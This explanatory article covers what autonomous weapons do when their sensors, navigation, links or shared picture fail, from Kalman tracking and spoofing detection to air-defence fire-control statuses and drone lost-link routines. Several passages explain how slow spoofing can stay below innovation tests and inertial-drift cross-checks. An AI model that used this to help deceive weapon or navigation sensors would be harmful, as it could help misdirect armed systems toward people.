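# Human takeover and fallback decisions when autonomous military systems lose sensor coverage

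## What does it mean for an autonomous weapon to lose sensor coverage?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once a person has activated it. It must observe its surroundings to do this, and its sensor coverage is the part of those surroundings that working sensors currently observe well enough to act on. Fog, hills and broken equipment reduce coverage, as do enemies who jam radio signals, damage sensors or feed them false signals. Coverage may shrink while the weapon is flying toward a target, and both continuing unchanged and turning back are then choices.

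Much of the military interest in autonomous weapons comes from the prospect of using them where communications are poor or absent. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes the belief that they could operate in such places, where traditional systems may not work. Forces are therefore likely to want autonomous weapons most where an enemy is also trying hardest to disrupt their sensors.

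### Three kinds of weapon

States have never agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons. Much of the discussion borrows its categories from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update. The categories turn on who chooses the target. How the weapon steers or finds its way has no bearing on them: a hypersonic missile that adjusts its own flight path is no more autonomous in this sense than one that does not, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

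A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. With a fire-and-forget missile, for example, a pilot picks out an enemy aircraft, fires and turns away, and the missile steers itself the rest of the way. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but the set of all tanks of a certain model does not.

The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s, is fully autonomous. It circles over a region for up to nine hours, waiting for radio emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source and attacks without anyone choosing that particular radar. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the core problem with autonomous weapons is that the environment triggers them, so the user does not know the exact target, time or place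 of the attack. The sensors have to supply those details at the moment of attack.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person watches and can stop. One example is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships. In its automatic mode, it detects, tracks and fires on incoming missiles by itself, but a sailor at a console can stop it.

Writers often call these three arrangements human in the loop, human out of the loop and human on the loop. The hardware alone does not determine which one applies. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve or abort each attack, which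 makes the Altius semi-autonomous in use. The arrangement depends on the permission state, meaning the set of actions that the software may carry out at a given moment without fresh human input. A force can change this state in software or by order, and could do so mid-mission in response to lost coverage.

### From measurements to a world model

A radar receives echoes, each with a distance, a direction and some error, and many of them come from birds, waves or electronic noise. Software turns the echoes into tracks, which are running estimates of each object's position, motion and identity. For each track, the software predicts where the object should be at the next sweep and looks for an echo near that point. It then moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction towards the echo, and further if the radar is precise and the prediction is uncertain. An echo that fits no track may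 start a new one. When no echo arrives, the software can continue a track by prediction alone, which engineers call coasting, but the track quickly becomes unreliable. If a jet flying at 250 metres per second begins a turn at three times the acceleration of gravity just as the radar fails, ten seconds later it will be about 1.4 kilometres from where a straight-line prediction puts it. The software combines its tracks with maps, the weapon's own position and evidence of identity, such as the coded radio replies that friendly aircraft send (identification friend or foe, or IFF), to form a world model, which is an estimate of what is nearby, where it is and what it will do next. Targeting decisions use this model, so an error at any earlier step can affect them.

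### Four losses that people confuse

Reports of a weapon that "went blind" or "lost contact" can refer to any of four failures, and each takes away something different.

If the weapon's own sensors fail, it stops receiving new measurements. Its software estimates the positions of objects it was already tracking from their past motion, then drops those tracks when they expire. New objects are the greater danger because they never enter the software's model of the scene. A bus that drives into the unobserved area produces no track, and software that treats "no track" as "nothing there" will represent the road as empty.

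A weapon that has lost its navigation may still observe its surroundings, but it can no longer reliably estimate its own position, often because someone has jammed the satellite signals it uses. A common backup estimates position by adding up the weapon's measured accelerations and turns, but the error grows with time. A camera can then keep a truck centred in its frame while the weapon's estimate of the truck's position on the map is a kilometre out. The weapon can still steer towards the truck, but it can't reliably obey limits drawn on a map, such as the edge of the permitted area or a ring around a hospital, because its software may place the weapon or the truck on the wrong side of the line.

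Lost link is the loss of the data connection between an uncrewed system and its operator. It cuts off the operator but leaves the system's own sensors working. The effect depends on how much the operator was doing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026, estimates that a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds and a commander who decides on the attack. Most uncrewed systems today need the link to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire, and without it they fall or drift off course. Others can keep operating. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives onto its target, could continue pursuing a selected target after the connection dropped, according to Just Security. The drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their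 flight paths after losing the radio signal. Once a Harpy is hunting for radars, no person takes part in its attack decision, so losing a link would not change that decision.

Sources disagree about how close current weapons are to that last case. Just Security cites reports that the Russian V2U drone can perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS also calls the V2U fully autonomous, but says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a machine that takes a goal and works out the route, target and method of attack by itself. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a drone can meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Harpy does, and still depend heavily on people to plan its mission.

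The fourth kind of loss is losing the picture that a weapon shares with other units. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic-warfare feeds and reports that civilians send through chatbots. It also helps units tell friend from foe and keep drones out of each other's way. A weapon cut off from such a network keeps its own sensors and perhaps its own operator, but loses information about anything beyond the range of those sensors and much of its information about where friendly forces are. An air-defence battery in this position may track an aircraft very well but have no good way to establish whose it is. CSIS argues that target selection is moving into the shared software. If so, losing the shared picture will increasingly resemble losing the weapon's own sensors.

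The difference between a lost link and a lost sensor matters most for plans that put a person in charge. A weapon that loses its link may still have a good view but cannot reach its operator. If it loses a sensor instead, a working link may give the operator nothing useful, because remote operators usually see through the weapon's own camera or radar. Handing over control then helps only if the operator has another source, such as a second drone, troops who can see the target or a shared picture that still works. An enemy with enough jammers can also attack the link, the satellite signals and the shared picture all at once, because they all travel by radio.

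### Missing data and false data

Each of these losses can leave the system with missing data or wrong data. Jamming mostly causes missing data, because noise drowns out the signal and the receiver gets nothing usable. Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver false signals that look genuine, so data keeps arriving but is wrong. Decoys also mislead sensors, but with physical objects. For instance, a camera may correctly detect the shape of a tank when the object is an inflatable copy.

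False data is harder to notice than missing data. When measurements stop, well-built software widens the uncertainty around each track every second, and that growth is a warning. But if false measurements arrive on schedule and roughly match the predictions, the software uses them to narrow the uncertainty around a wrong estimate. A spoofer who shifts a drone's apparent position by a few metres at a time can keep every step small enough to pass as ordinary error, so the operator's screen looks normal throughout.

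Missing data can be hard to spot. A dead camera is obvious, but a working camera whose software overlooks a person gives no sign of a gap. Self-driving cars have the same problem. *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) draws on an analysis that sorted San Francisco crashes into four kinds, two of which were perception failures. In missed detections, the software overlooked something real. In possible false detections, it may have reacted to something that was not there. Both kinds of failure can happen with working sensors and without enemy interference.

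Missing data can also lead a weapon to a false conclusion. Suppose a force restricts a weapon to attacking other machines, such as uncrewed drones, so that it never targets people. Atherton's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* quotes the researcher Arthur Holland Michel on this example. He points out that even with the restriction in force, incomplete data about a building could lead the weapon to target the people there.

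Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), goes further and argues that such failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. In UNIDIR's announcement of the report, Holland Michel says that all complex weapons fail, but that autonomous ones are unique in how wide and unforeseeable their failures are. That seems right about particular failures, since nobody can list every scene that will confuse a weapon's software. But it seems too strong about kinds of failure, because jamming, spoofing and decoys are familiar enough that the Department of Defense names all three in its definition of failure. A designer can therefore decide in advance what the weapon should do when its sensor data degrades, even without foreseeing how that will happen.

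### Five options

That decision comes down to five options, some of which a force can combine:

1. Continue the mission on the existing world model, coasting tracks included.
2. Withhold fire, which means starting no new engagement while the weapon goes on moving and observing.
3. Abort the attack or the mission, and return to base or to some safe place.
4. Hand over to a person, who takes up the decision or the controls.
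5. Widen the permission state, so that the machine may do alone what previously needed a person's input.

None of the five is always safe. Continuing on a wrong heading, for example, can take an aircraft into a country that is not at war. In March 2022 a Soviet-built Tu-141 reconnaissance drone weighing about six tonnes strayed from the war in Ukraine, crossed Romania and Hungary, and crashed in Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. Neither Russia nor Ukraine accepted ownership, so it is hard for outsiders to establish the cause.

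Withholding fire can endanger people when the weapon is their only protection. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew had been tracking the jet but did not recognise the attack in time. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, the frigate never fired, and 37 sailors died.

A drone that returns home automatically needs a sound estimate of where home is. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone, days after the US-led coalition in Afghanistan reported that operators had lost control of an aircraft near the Iranian border. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that jamming had cut the link and pushed the drone onto autopilot, and that false satellite signals had then guided it to a landing in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. Whether or not the engineer's account is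 true, an automatic return that relies on satellite navigation gives an enemy who can fake the signals a way to steer the aircraft.

People can misidentify a target even when every system is working. On 29 August 2021, American personnel using a drone over Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, mistook its driver for a bomber and fired. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The personnel had live video and hours to study it. An operator who suddenly had to take over from a machine that had just lost sensor coverage would have far less information and time.

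For the fifth option, Just Security offers a hypothetical. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered for cover. The attack might still succeed if someone let the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. But the commander approved an attack on one formation in one place, and the drones would now be choosing among whatever vehicles they found, based on outdated reconnaissance.

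## How can a system tell that its picture of the world is no longer reliable?

A weapon can't choose sensibly among those options unless its onboard software can detect that its picture of the world is no longer reliable. The software can track the uncertainty in its estimates, which should grow once measurements stop. It can also compare incoming data with its own predictions, with readings from other sensors, or with the data that engineers used to build it. No single check catches every kind of false data.

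### Predicting and correcting

Most trackers use some version of the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The filter maintains a belief, meaning the probabilities that a system assigns to the possible states of the world, and stores it as a best estimate, x, and a variance, P, which measures how far off the estimate may be. If the filter's assumptions hold, the truth lies within one standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the estimate about 68% of the time. For a truck, x contains a position and a velocity, and P is a small matrix.

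In the predict step, the filter moves the estimate forward with a motion model, A, and adds an allowance, Q, for manoeuvres that the model can't foresee:

x⁻ = Ax and P⁻ = APAᵀ + Q

In the update step, a measurement, y, arrives with error variance R. The matrix C converts the predicted state into the measurement that the sensor should produce if the prediction is right. The filter then corrects the prediction:

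x = x⁻ + K(y − Cx⁻) and P = P⁻ − KCP⁻, where K = P⁻Cᵀ(CP⁻Cᵀ + R)⁻¹

The innovation is the difference between the actual and expected measurement, y − Cx⁻, and K sets how much of it the filter adds to its prediction. Suppose the software predicts that a truck is 1,000 metres down a road, with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and a radar with a standard deviation of 10 metres puts it at 1,030. K is then 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. The new estimate is 1,024 metres, and its standard deviation drops to about 9 metres.

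Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out what happens when some measurements never arrive. They multiplied both of the filter's correction terms by a switch that equals 1 when a measurement arrives and 0 when it doesn't. At 0, the update step changes nothing and the filter coasts, predicting again from its last prediction. They showed that, for a linear system with bell-curve errors, this gives the smallest error variance possible with the available information, though there may be very little of it.

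### A minute without measurements

For an object that moves at roughly constant velocity, the variance of its position after t seconds of coasting is

sₓ² + sᵥ²t² + qt³/3

Here sₓ and sᵥ are the standard deviations of position and velocity at the last update, with the two errors assumed independent, and q sets how strongly unpredictable acceleration disturbs the velocity. Take sₓ = 20 m, sᵥ = 5 m/s and q = 10 m²/s³, which might suit a truck whose driver brakes and turns a lot. If the same figures apply in both horizontal directions, coasting gives:

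| Time since last measurement | Standard deviation | Radius that contains the truck with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 79 m | 190 m |
| 30 s | 336 m | 820 m |
| 60 s | 900 m | 2.2 km |

At 60 seconds, the qt³/3 term accounts for 89% of the variance. Even a perfect fix on the truck's position at the moment of failure would reduce the 900 metres by less than one metre, so a more precise radar would barely help and the weapon needs a new measurement.

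These figures are reliable only if q suits the target. After ten seconds, the turning jet in the earlier example was 1.4 kilometres from its predicted position. A filter tuned for trucks would still have given a standard deviation of 79 metres, less than a fifteenth of the actual error.

### Why identity fails differently

Position uncertainty grows smoothly during an outage and shrinks once the radar recovers. The system may still know which vehicle is which after a long outage, or it may lose this almost at once, depending on what else is nearby. If a truck is alone on a road, an echo that later appears near its predicted position probably comes from the same truck. If a second vehicle was 300 metres away when the radar failed, the software can usually still match each returning echo to the right track after ten seconds. After 30 seconds, the two areas of uncertainty overlap so much that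 position barely helps to tell the vehicles apart.

Say that the first track was 90% likely to be hostile, the second was 40% likely, and the software is now equally likely to have swapped them or kept them straight. The chance that the vehicle now under the first track's label is hostile is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

The second track also moves to 65%. By this time the radar may have located both vehicles to within ten metres, but more sweeps won't help, because a position measurement contains no information about which vehicle was which before the gap. Telling them apart takes new evidence of identity, such as an IFF reply or a clear camera view. Whether 65% could ever justify firing depends on how serious each kind of mistake would be.

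Simple trackers hide the problem because they assign each echo to the nearest predicted track and carry over the old label, including its 90% confidence. The operator sees a sharp, steady track with an out-of-date identity. More thorough trackers keep every plausible pairing until evidence rules it out, but the number of pairings grows quickly. Five vehicles that mingle during an outage can be matched to their earlier tracks in 120 ways.

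### How many measurements can a filter lose?

Radars and data links often lose some measurements without failing completely. Sinopoli and colleagues asked how many a filter can lose before its average error grows without limit. In their model, each measurement arrives with probability λ, independently of the others. For systems in which errors grow on their own, they proved that there is a critical arrival rate above which the expected error variance stays bounded. The variance can grow without limit if the arrival rate is at or below that value.

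When the state is a single number whose error grows by a factor α at every step, each missed measurement multiplies the error variance by α². If measurements arrive at rate λ, each one goes missing with probability 1 − λ. The average variance therefore stays bounded only if (1 − λ)α² is less than 1, so λ must exceed a critical rate of 1 − 1/α². In the paper's example, α was 1.25, which gives a critical rate of 0.36. In simulations of that system, the estimation error grew dramatically at an arrival rate of 0.3 but not at 0.4. For more complicated systems, the formula gives only a lower bound on the critical rate.

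An inertial navigator's estimate of its own height is unstable. Gravity weakens with altitude, so a navigator that overestimates its height subtracts too little gravity from its measured acceleration and computes an even greater height. An altimeter or satellite signal has to keep correcting the estimate.

For the truck, by contrast, an old error under a constant-velocity model grows in proportion to time and does not compound, so α is 1 and the formula gives a bound of zero. Independent measurements arriving at any steady rate, however low, keep the average variance finite, because long gaps become rare faster than the variance grows within them. But an average over many gaps doesn't bound the error during one particular engagement, and jamming tends to remove measurements in long blocks. Mo and Sinopoli (2012), in a sequel with the same main title, analysed losses in which a link switches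 between good and bad periods, which is closer to what a jammer produces.

### Innovation tests

The check that needs the least extra computation uses the innovation, which the filter already computes. In the radar example, the expected spread of the innovation was √(400 + 100), or about 22 metres, so an innovation of 30 metres was not unusual. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off at 67 metres. If the filter's assumptions hold, the alarm will go off by chance about once in 370 measurements, or every 37 seconds for a sensor that reports ten times a second. Engineers therefore usually look for a run of large innovations before they conclude that something has failed.

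Such a test catches sudden faults: a sensor that sticks or jumps, a crude spoofing attempt, or a target that manoeuvres far harder than the model allows for. It is poor at detecting gradual spoofing. Suppose a spoofer moves the truck's apparent position by an extra five metres at every sweep, while the standard deviation of the filter's prediction stays at 20 metres. The innovation settles at only about six metres, far below the limit of 67, even though the track is a kilometre off after 200 sweeps.

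The test is also weakest just after an outage, when the software is most likely to attach an echo to the wrong track. After a minute of predicting the truck's position without new detections, an echo 1.8 kilometres from the prediction is only two standard deviations away and passes easily.

### Surprise in learned world models

Newer robots often replace the hand-written motion model with a neural network that learns to predict the next sensor readings. The network produces one set of probabilities before an observation, p, and another after it, q. The software measures how far they differ with Σ q log(q/p), which researchers call Bayesian surprise. This is the equivalent of the innovation, the difference between predicted and actual readings.

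Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, used a surprise score to decide which sensors a simulated car should ignore. They corrupted up to five of its inputs with glare, random noise, jitter or delay, without flagging the faults to the software, and had it search for the combination of inputs that produced the least surprise. As more inputs failed, the unmodified software's driving scores often fell to near or below zero, while those of the version that could drop sensors declined only mildly in most tests. Delay did the most consistent harm. The experiment always left at least one input uncorrupted, which a force under attack can't count on.

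For a system with only one sensor, the same researchers rejected any frame that the network reconstructed with an error more than five standard deviations from normal. The software then relied on its own predictions, which drift from reality, until an acceptable frame arrived. On a separate video-prediction model, this kind of filtering raised an average quality score for corrupted input from 0.755 to 0.810.

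Learned models can handle short sensor gaps quite well. In *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025), a team of simulated agents succeeded in 91.4% of attempts with working sensors and 85.2% when one agent's audio was blanked at random for half of the steps. But random blanks leave frequent good readings in between, so a 30-second burst of jamming could produce a much larger drop in success. *MEMBOT* (2025) notes that most earlier work did not model outages that persist over time, and that thorough tests of explicit sensor outages are still fairly rare.

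A large change in a system's internal representation doesn't necessarily mean that its task will fail. In *Beyond Task Success*, Lee and Zhang (2026) applied ten kinds of degradation to a robot planner that had to move a simulated drawer. They took the plan that ranked first out of 300 with clean images and checked its rank with degraded ones. Overexposed images changed the network's internal representation heavily, but the plan's median rank stayed at 1. Replacing the newest frame with the previous one changed the representation much less, but the plan's median rank fell to 19. Replacing an older frame instead left the median rank at 1.

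Success rates followed neither pattern. The planner completed 60% of the 50 tasks with clean images, 50% with overexposed ones and 66% with images ten steps old, and all of these differences could be due to chance. A surprise score therefore shows that something has changed but is a poor guide to whether the change matters. The result does support checking how old the latest frame is, which takes very little computation.

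### Navigation integrity checks

A satellite-navigation receiver solves for its three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Signals from four satellites are enough to calculate these four unknowns but not to check the result. With a fifth, the receiver can test whether the signals agree, and with a sixth it can usually identify and discard a faulty one. Aviation receivers also calculate a protection level, a radius around the estimated position that should contain the true position except in very rare cases. They raise an alarm when this radius exceeds the limit for the current task, which is 556 metres for a basic satellite-guided approach to a runway. A weapon could use its protection level to check whether it is outside a restricted zone. If the level is 300 metres, the weapon can't establish that it is outside unless its estimated position is at least 300 metres beyond the zone's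 edge.

These checks work well for detecting broken satellites and bad reception, which is what engineers designed them for. But a spoofer who imitates all the satellites at once can produce signals that agree perfectly on a false position. Comparing that position with one from an inertial navigator, which uses no radio, reveals a sudden shift. A slow shift is harder to detect because the inertial navigator drifts too. The type on an airliner drifts by roughly a nautical mile an hour, or half a metre per second, so a spoofer who moves the false position more slowly than that can keep the disagreement within the expected range. Shifting an aircraft by a kilometre this way would take over half an hour. Small drones usually carry much cheaper units that drift faster, so a spoofer can move the false position faster without being detected.

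### Comparison between independent sensors

An inflatable tank may look real in an ordinary camera image but wrong in a thermal one. Comparing readings from sensors that work on different principles is therefore among the better defences against decoys and the failure of a single sensor. When two readings conflict, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, though a third sensor may settle it.

Sensors are independent only if different things break them. Zollicoffer and colleagues chose not to rely on duplicate sensors because the same noise would affect all of them. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, warn that redundancy can also make a system more complex or weaken an operator's oversight of it.

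Many modern detectors merge their sensor data early and train one network on the mixture, instead of comparing the sensors. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, tested how this affects detectors for self-driving cars, which combine cameras with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. They also built a redesigned version with a separate path for camera data, and trained it on examples in which one type of sensor was missing. The scores below are for BEVFusion, a widely used detector, on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections.

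| Simulated condition | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| All cameras lost | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| Lidar lost | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| Darkest night (affects cameras only) | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| Thickest fog (affects both) | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Heaviest snow (affects both) | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The original network scored zero without lidar, even though a dead lidar is easy to notice and the cameras still worked, because it had never learned to manage with cameras alone. The redesigned network did about as well as a camera-only detector, which scored 32.6 on the same data. When the researchers left lidar failures out of the training examples, the score without lidar was only 5.2. *MambaFusion* (2026) also trained its detector with sensors missing at random, and the detector kept 67.3% of its normal score without lidar and 85.2% without cameras. Networks can evidently learn to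 cope with failures that their designers include in training. Heavy snow is harder to handle because it corrupts both sensors at once and leaves the network little reliable data.

A system can also cope with a sensor failure without reporting it. The redesigned detector uses a number to set how much it relies on lidar when it interprets camera images. That number fell from 0.81 to about 0.49 when the lidar stopped working, but Zhang and colleagues caution that it is not a calibrated estimate of the sensor's reliability.

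A sensor can also keep sending data in the right format, on time and correctly aligned, after the content has become nearly useless. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Repair Before You Fuse*. One car detector scored 85.9 in clear conditions and 34.6 in simulated snow. They raised the snow score to 54.7 by adding small networks inside the detector to correct the sensor data. A check that only confirms data is arriving would have passed in all these tests.

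### Detection of unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can also use out-of-distribution detection, which records how the network represents ordinary inputs and flags new inputs that fall far outside that range. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) records how densely the network's internal features normally cluster for each class of object, then measures how far new inputs depart from that pattern. Its confidence estimates were better than those from standard methods on ordinary driving data and under ten kinds of camera and lidar corruption.

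A check of this kind can detect fog, mud on a lens or a landscape unlike the training sites. It also tends to react to things that are new but harmless. A system trained on desert footage might flag every scene in a forest, and a crew that gets constant alarms will probably raise the threshold or stop paying attention. A good threshold is hard to choose anyway, because it should be based on examples of the unexpected.

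An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can miss errors involving familiar objects. Atherton describes a 2020 presentation in which an executive of a military sensor company boasted that its algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video, the software marked a person walking through a parking lot and a tree as identical targets. Because people and trees are common, such an alarm might well not have gone off.

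### Calibrated and conformal uncertainty

A detector is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it gives a confidence of 80%. Neural networks are often overconfident. The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant that engineers choose using data held back from training. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found that this failed on models that interpret degraded images. According to the paper, scaling redistributes probability but can't separate right answers from wrong ones unless the scores already do.

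Good calibration can also hide poor performance. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence estimates in fog, but the detector still got worse at locating objects. In another study it reviews, a detector applied to unfamiliar data erred mostly by missing objects, which calibration doesn't address because a missed object has no confidence score to correct. Both studies set their detection thresholds on ordinary data, so those thresholds couldn't guarantee any particular miss rate once conditions changed.

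Conformal prediction comes closer to a guarantee. Engineers take a set of labelled images that the network has not trained on, for example 999 of them, score how badly the network's output fits each image's true label, and find the 900th smallest score. For a new image, the software lists every label whose score is no higher than that. The list contains the right label at least 90% of the time, however poor the network is. An ambiguous vehicle might produce the list "tank, truck", which the system could use as a signal to withhold fire.

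The guarantee has two weaknesses for a weapon. It is an average, so if smoke makes up a fifth of cases, a system could reach 90% overall by being right 97.5% of the time in clear air and 60% in smoke. It also requires new images to come from the same mix of conditions as the 999. An enemy who camouflages vehicles or builds decoys deliberately changes that mix.

### Confident errors

Calibration and conformal prediction assume that new data will resemble the data used to set them up, and innovation tests assume that the motion model is about right. Outside those conditions, a network can assign near-certainty to a wrong answer. A classifier that separates tanks from trucks gives each a score and converts the gap between the scores into a probability. A gap of 2 becomes 88%, and a gap of 10 becomes 99.995%. Training does not force the gap to shrink for an object that is neither. The gap can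 be enormous if the object has an extreme value of some feature that separated tanks from trucks in the training images.

In *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel argues that a weapon's data must be complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop it, and that combat makes all four harder to achieve. Spazian and colleagues list the most common faults as incomplete, low-quality or false data, and differences between development and deployment. A system can detect much of the missing data through simple health checks and rising uncertainty in its estimates, and some of the false data by comparing sensors. Differences from the development data are the most troublesome, because engineers usually use that same data to set the alarms.

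Asking the AI to check its own work is unlikely to solve this problem. Cummings's paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy lists the lack of reliable self-verification as one reason generative AI is unsuitable for weapons. The people who receive the AI's output may be no better able to detect its errors. Holland Michel gave Atherton the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. The soldiers who receive that rating wouldn't necessarily know it was wrong, and might not have time to examine it.

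Testing helps with the errors it uncovers. If trials show that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that mistake. Atherton contrasts this with an infrared sensor that mistakes the heat from a cluster of radiators for a group of people. If testing never revealed that error, the soldiers would have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

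## What do weapons in service do when they lose sight or contact?

Published rules for weapons in service deal mostly with lost contact, which is much easier to detect than an error the system makes with high confidence. An air-defence crew notices when it loses radio contact, and a drone's computer can count the seconds since the last command arrived. After losing contact, an air-defence crew carries on under standing orders, a reusable drone flies a routine its operators loaded beforehand, and a one-way munition usually keeps going.

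### An air-defence unit cut off from headquarters

The U.S. Army uses the term "autonomous operations" when a firing unit has lost voice, data and chat contact with every higher headquarters. "Autonomous" here describes people rather than machines. Under *FM 3-01* (2020), the Army's field manual for air and missile defence, the commander of a unit in this situation takes full responsibility for what the unit shoots at and what it lets through.

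The effect of losing contact depends on how closely headquarters was controlling the unit. Under centralised control, a crew must ask a higher headquarters for permission before each engagement, and losing contact removes that step. Under decentralised control, headquarters watches and steps in only when it sees a problem, such as two units about to fire at the same aircraft, so losing contact removes that supervision. The commander gains the authority to decide on engagements, but the procedure does not expand what the unit's software may do on its own. The rules of engagement and all earlier directives stay in force, so the commander may not engage new kinds of target.

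Some weapons also depend on the network more than others. Orders to engage aircraft typically reach crews of Patriot, a long-range missile system, over voice and data links. Crews of Avenger, a short-range launcher mounted on a light truck, more often decide for themselves after identifying an aircraft by eye. An Avenger crew is therefore affected far less than a Patriot battery when the network is jammed, but has more trouble in fog.

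### Orders that need a link and permissions that don't

Headquarters uses fire control orders to direct particular engagements as they happen. "Hold fire" is an emergency order, mainly meant to protect friendly and neutral aircraft. The crew must stop shooting and, if technically possible, keep missiles already in flight from hitting. "Cease fire" stops the firing sequence against one target, but the unit may go on tracking it, and any missile in flight continues to the intercept. Commanders normally use it to stop two units from attacking the same target. If a commander discovers that a target is friendly and mistakenly says "cease fire" instead of "hold fire", a missile already in flight will continue toward it.

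Patriot and THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles, have an additional order called "engage hold". It stops a system in automatic mode from engaging one specified target on its own. The order applies to the target's track, so it protects the right aircraft only while the software keeps that aircraft matched to that track. A gap in sensor coverage can break the match.

A unit that has lost all contact can't receive any of these orders. It still has its weapons control status, a standing permission that an air-defence commander declares in advance for a certain area and time. There are three:

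| Status | Contact identified as hostile | Unidentified contact |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Fire only in self-defence or on a higher authority's order | Fire only in self-defence or on a higher authority's order |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | May engage | May not engage |
| Weapons free | May engage | May engage |

Even "weapons free" forbids attacks on aircraft that the crew has positively identified as friendly. The right of self-defence applies under all three weapons control statuses, so a unit under attack may shoot back at an attacker it can't identify. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper, notes that whether this right extends to defending others depends on the instructions in force. A battery that loses contact under "weapons hold" could therefore shoot down a missile aimed at itself but might have no authority to stop one aimed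 at a fuel depot next door.

A commander who sets a unit's weapons control status is also deciding, perhaps without thinking of it that way, what the unit will do if identification fails. Suppose a radar is tracking ten aircraft when the battery's IFF equipment breaks, and the crew has no other way to identify them. Under "weapons tight", the crew may engage none of the ten unless one attacks, while under "weapons free" it may engage all of them, including friendly aircraft that were off limits a minute earlier. The same fault therefore makes a unit under "weapons tight" more likely to let an enemy through and a unit under "weapons free" more likely to shoot down a friendly aircraft.

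The protection under "weapons tight" also depends on what counts as hostile, and each theatre sets its own criteria. The Army manual's examples include an aircraft that starts an attack and one that doesn't return the right friendly code. If a force treats a missing code as sufficient, it will classify a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder as hostile rather than unidentified, and a crew under "weapons tight" may fire at it.

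Crews that can't identify aircraft directly can use procedural identification, which sorts aircraft by where, when, how high and in which direction they fly. Friendly pilots might agree to fly in a particular corridor. This works without a live data link or IFF, but the crew needs the current plan, and a unit that has been out of contact for hours may have an old one.

Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because their flight paths are distinctive, and the manual says forces generally consider them hostile. A commander can set different statuses for different kinds of target, so a unit could be free to engage missiles but under "weapons tight" for aircraft. That limits the damage from an IFF failure, as long as the radar doesn't mistake an aircraft for a missile.

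### Lost-link routines for uncrewed aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft has no commander on board to take over, so its operators must plan for a lost link in advance. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's definition of the term, which Angle of Attack's *Lost Link (LL)* reproduces, the aircraft will carry out a "predictable or planned maneuver". If air traffic controllers know the plan, they can keep other aircraft out of the way.

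Most lost-link routines combine a few simple actions. The aircraft hovers or circles for a while in case the link returns. It may also climb, which helps it clear obstacles and can restore a line of sight to the ground antenna. If the link does not return, the aircraft flies to a chosen point and lands. On the X10, a small quadcopter from the American company Skydio, the operator can set before take-off whether the drone hovers or returns, how long it waits, how high it climbs and whether it lands at the end. The operator can also have it navigate back by camera instead of GPS, which is useful when an enemy is jamming both the link and the satellite signals.

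The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, stores a list of waypoints called an emergency mission. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Manual 11-2MQ-9, Volume 3* (2023) requires crews to check the emergency mission's status at least once an hour. When returning from distant areas, pilots must also delete waypoints as they pass them, until the whole route is within radio range (typically 70 nautical miles) of the crew at the airfield.

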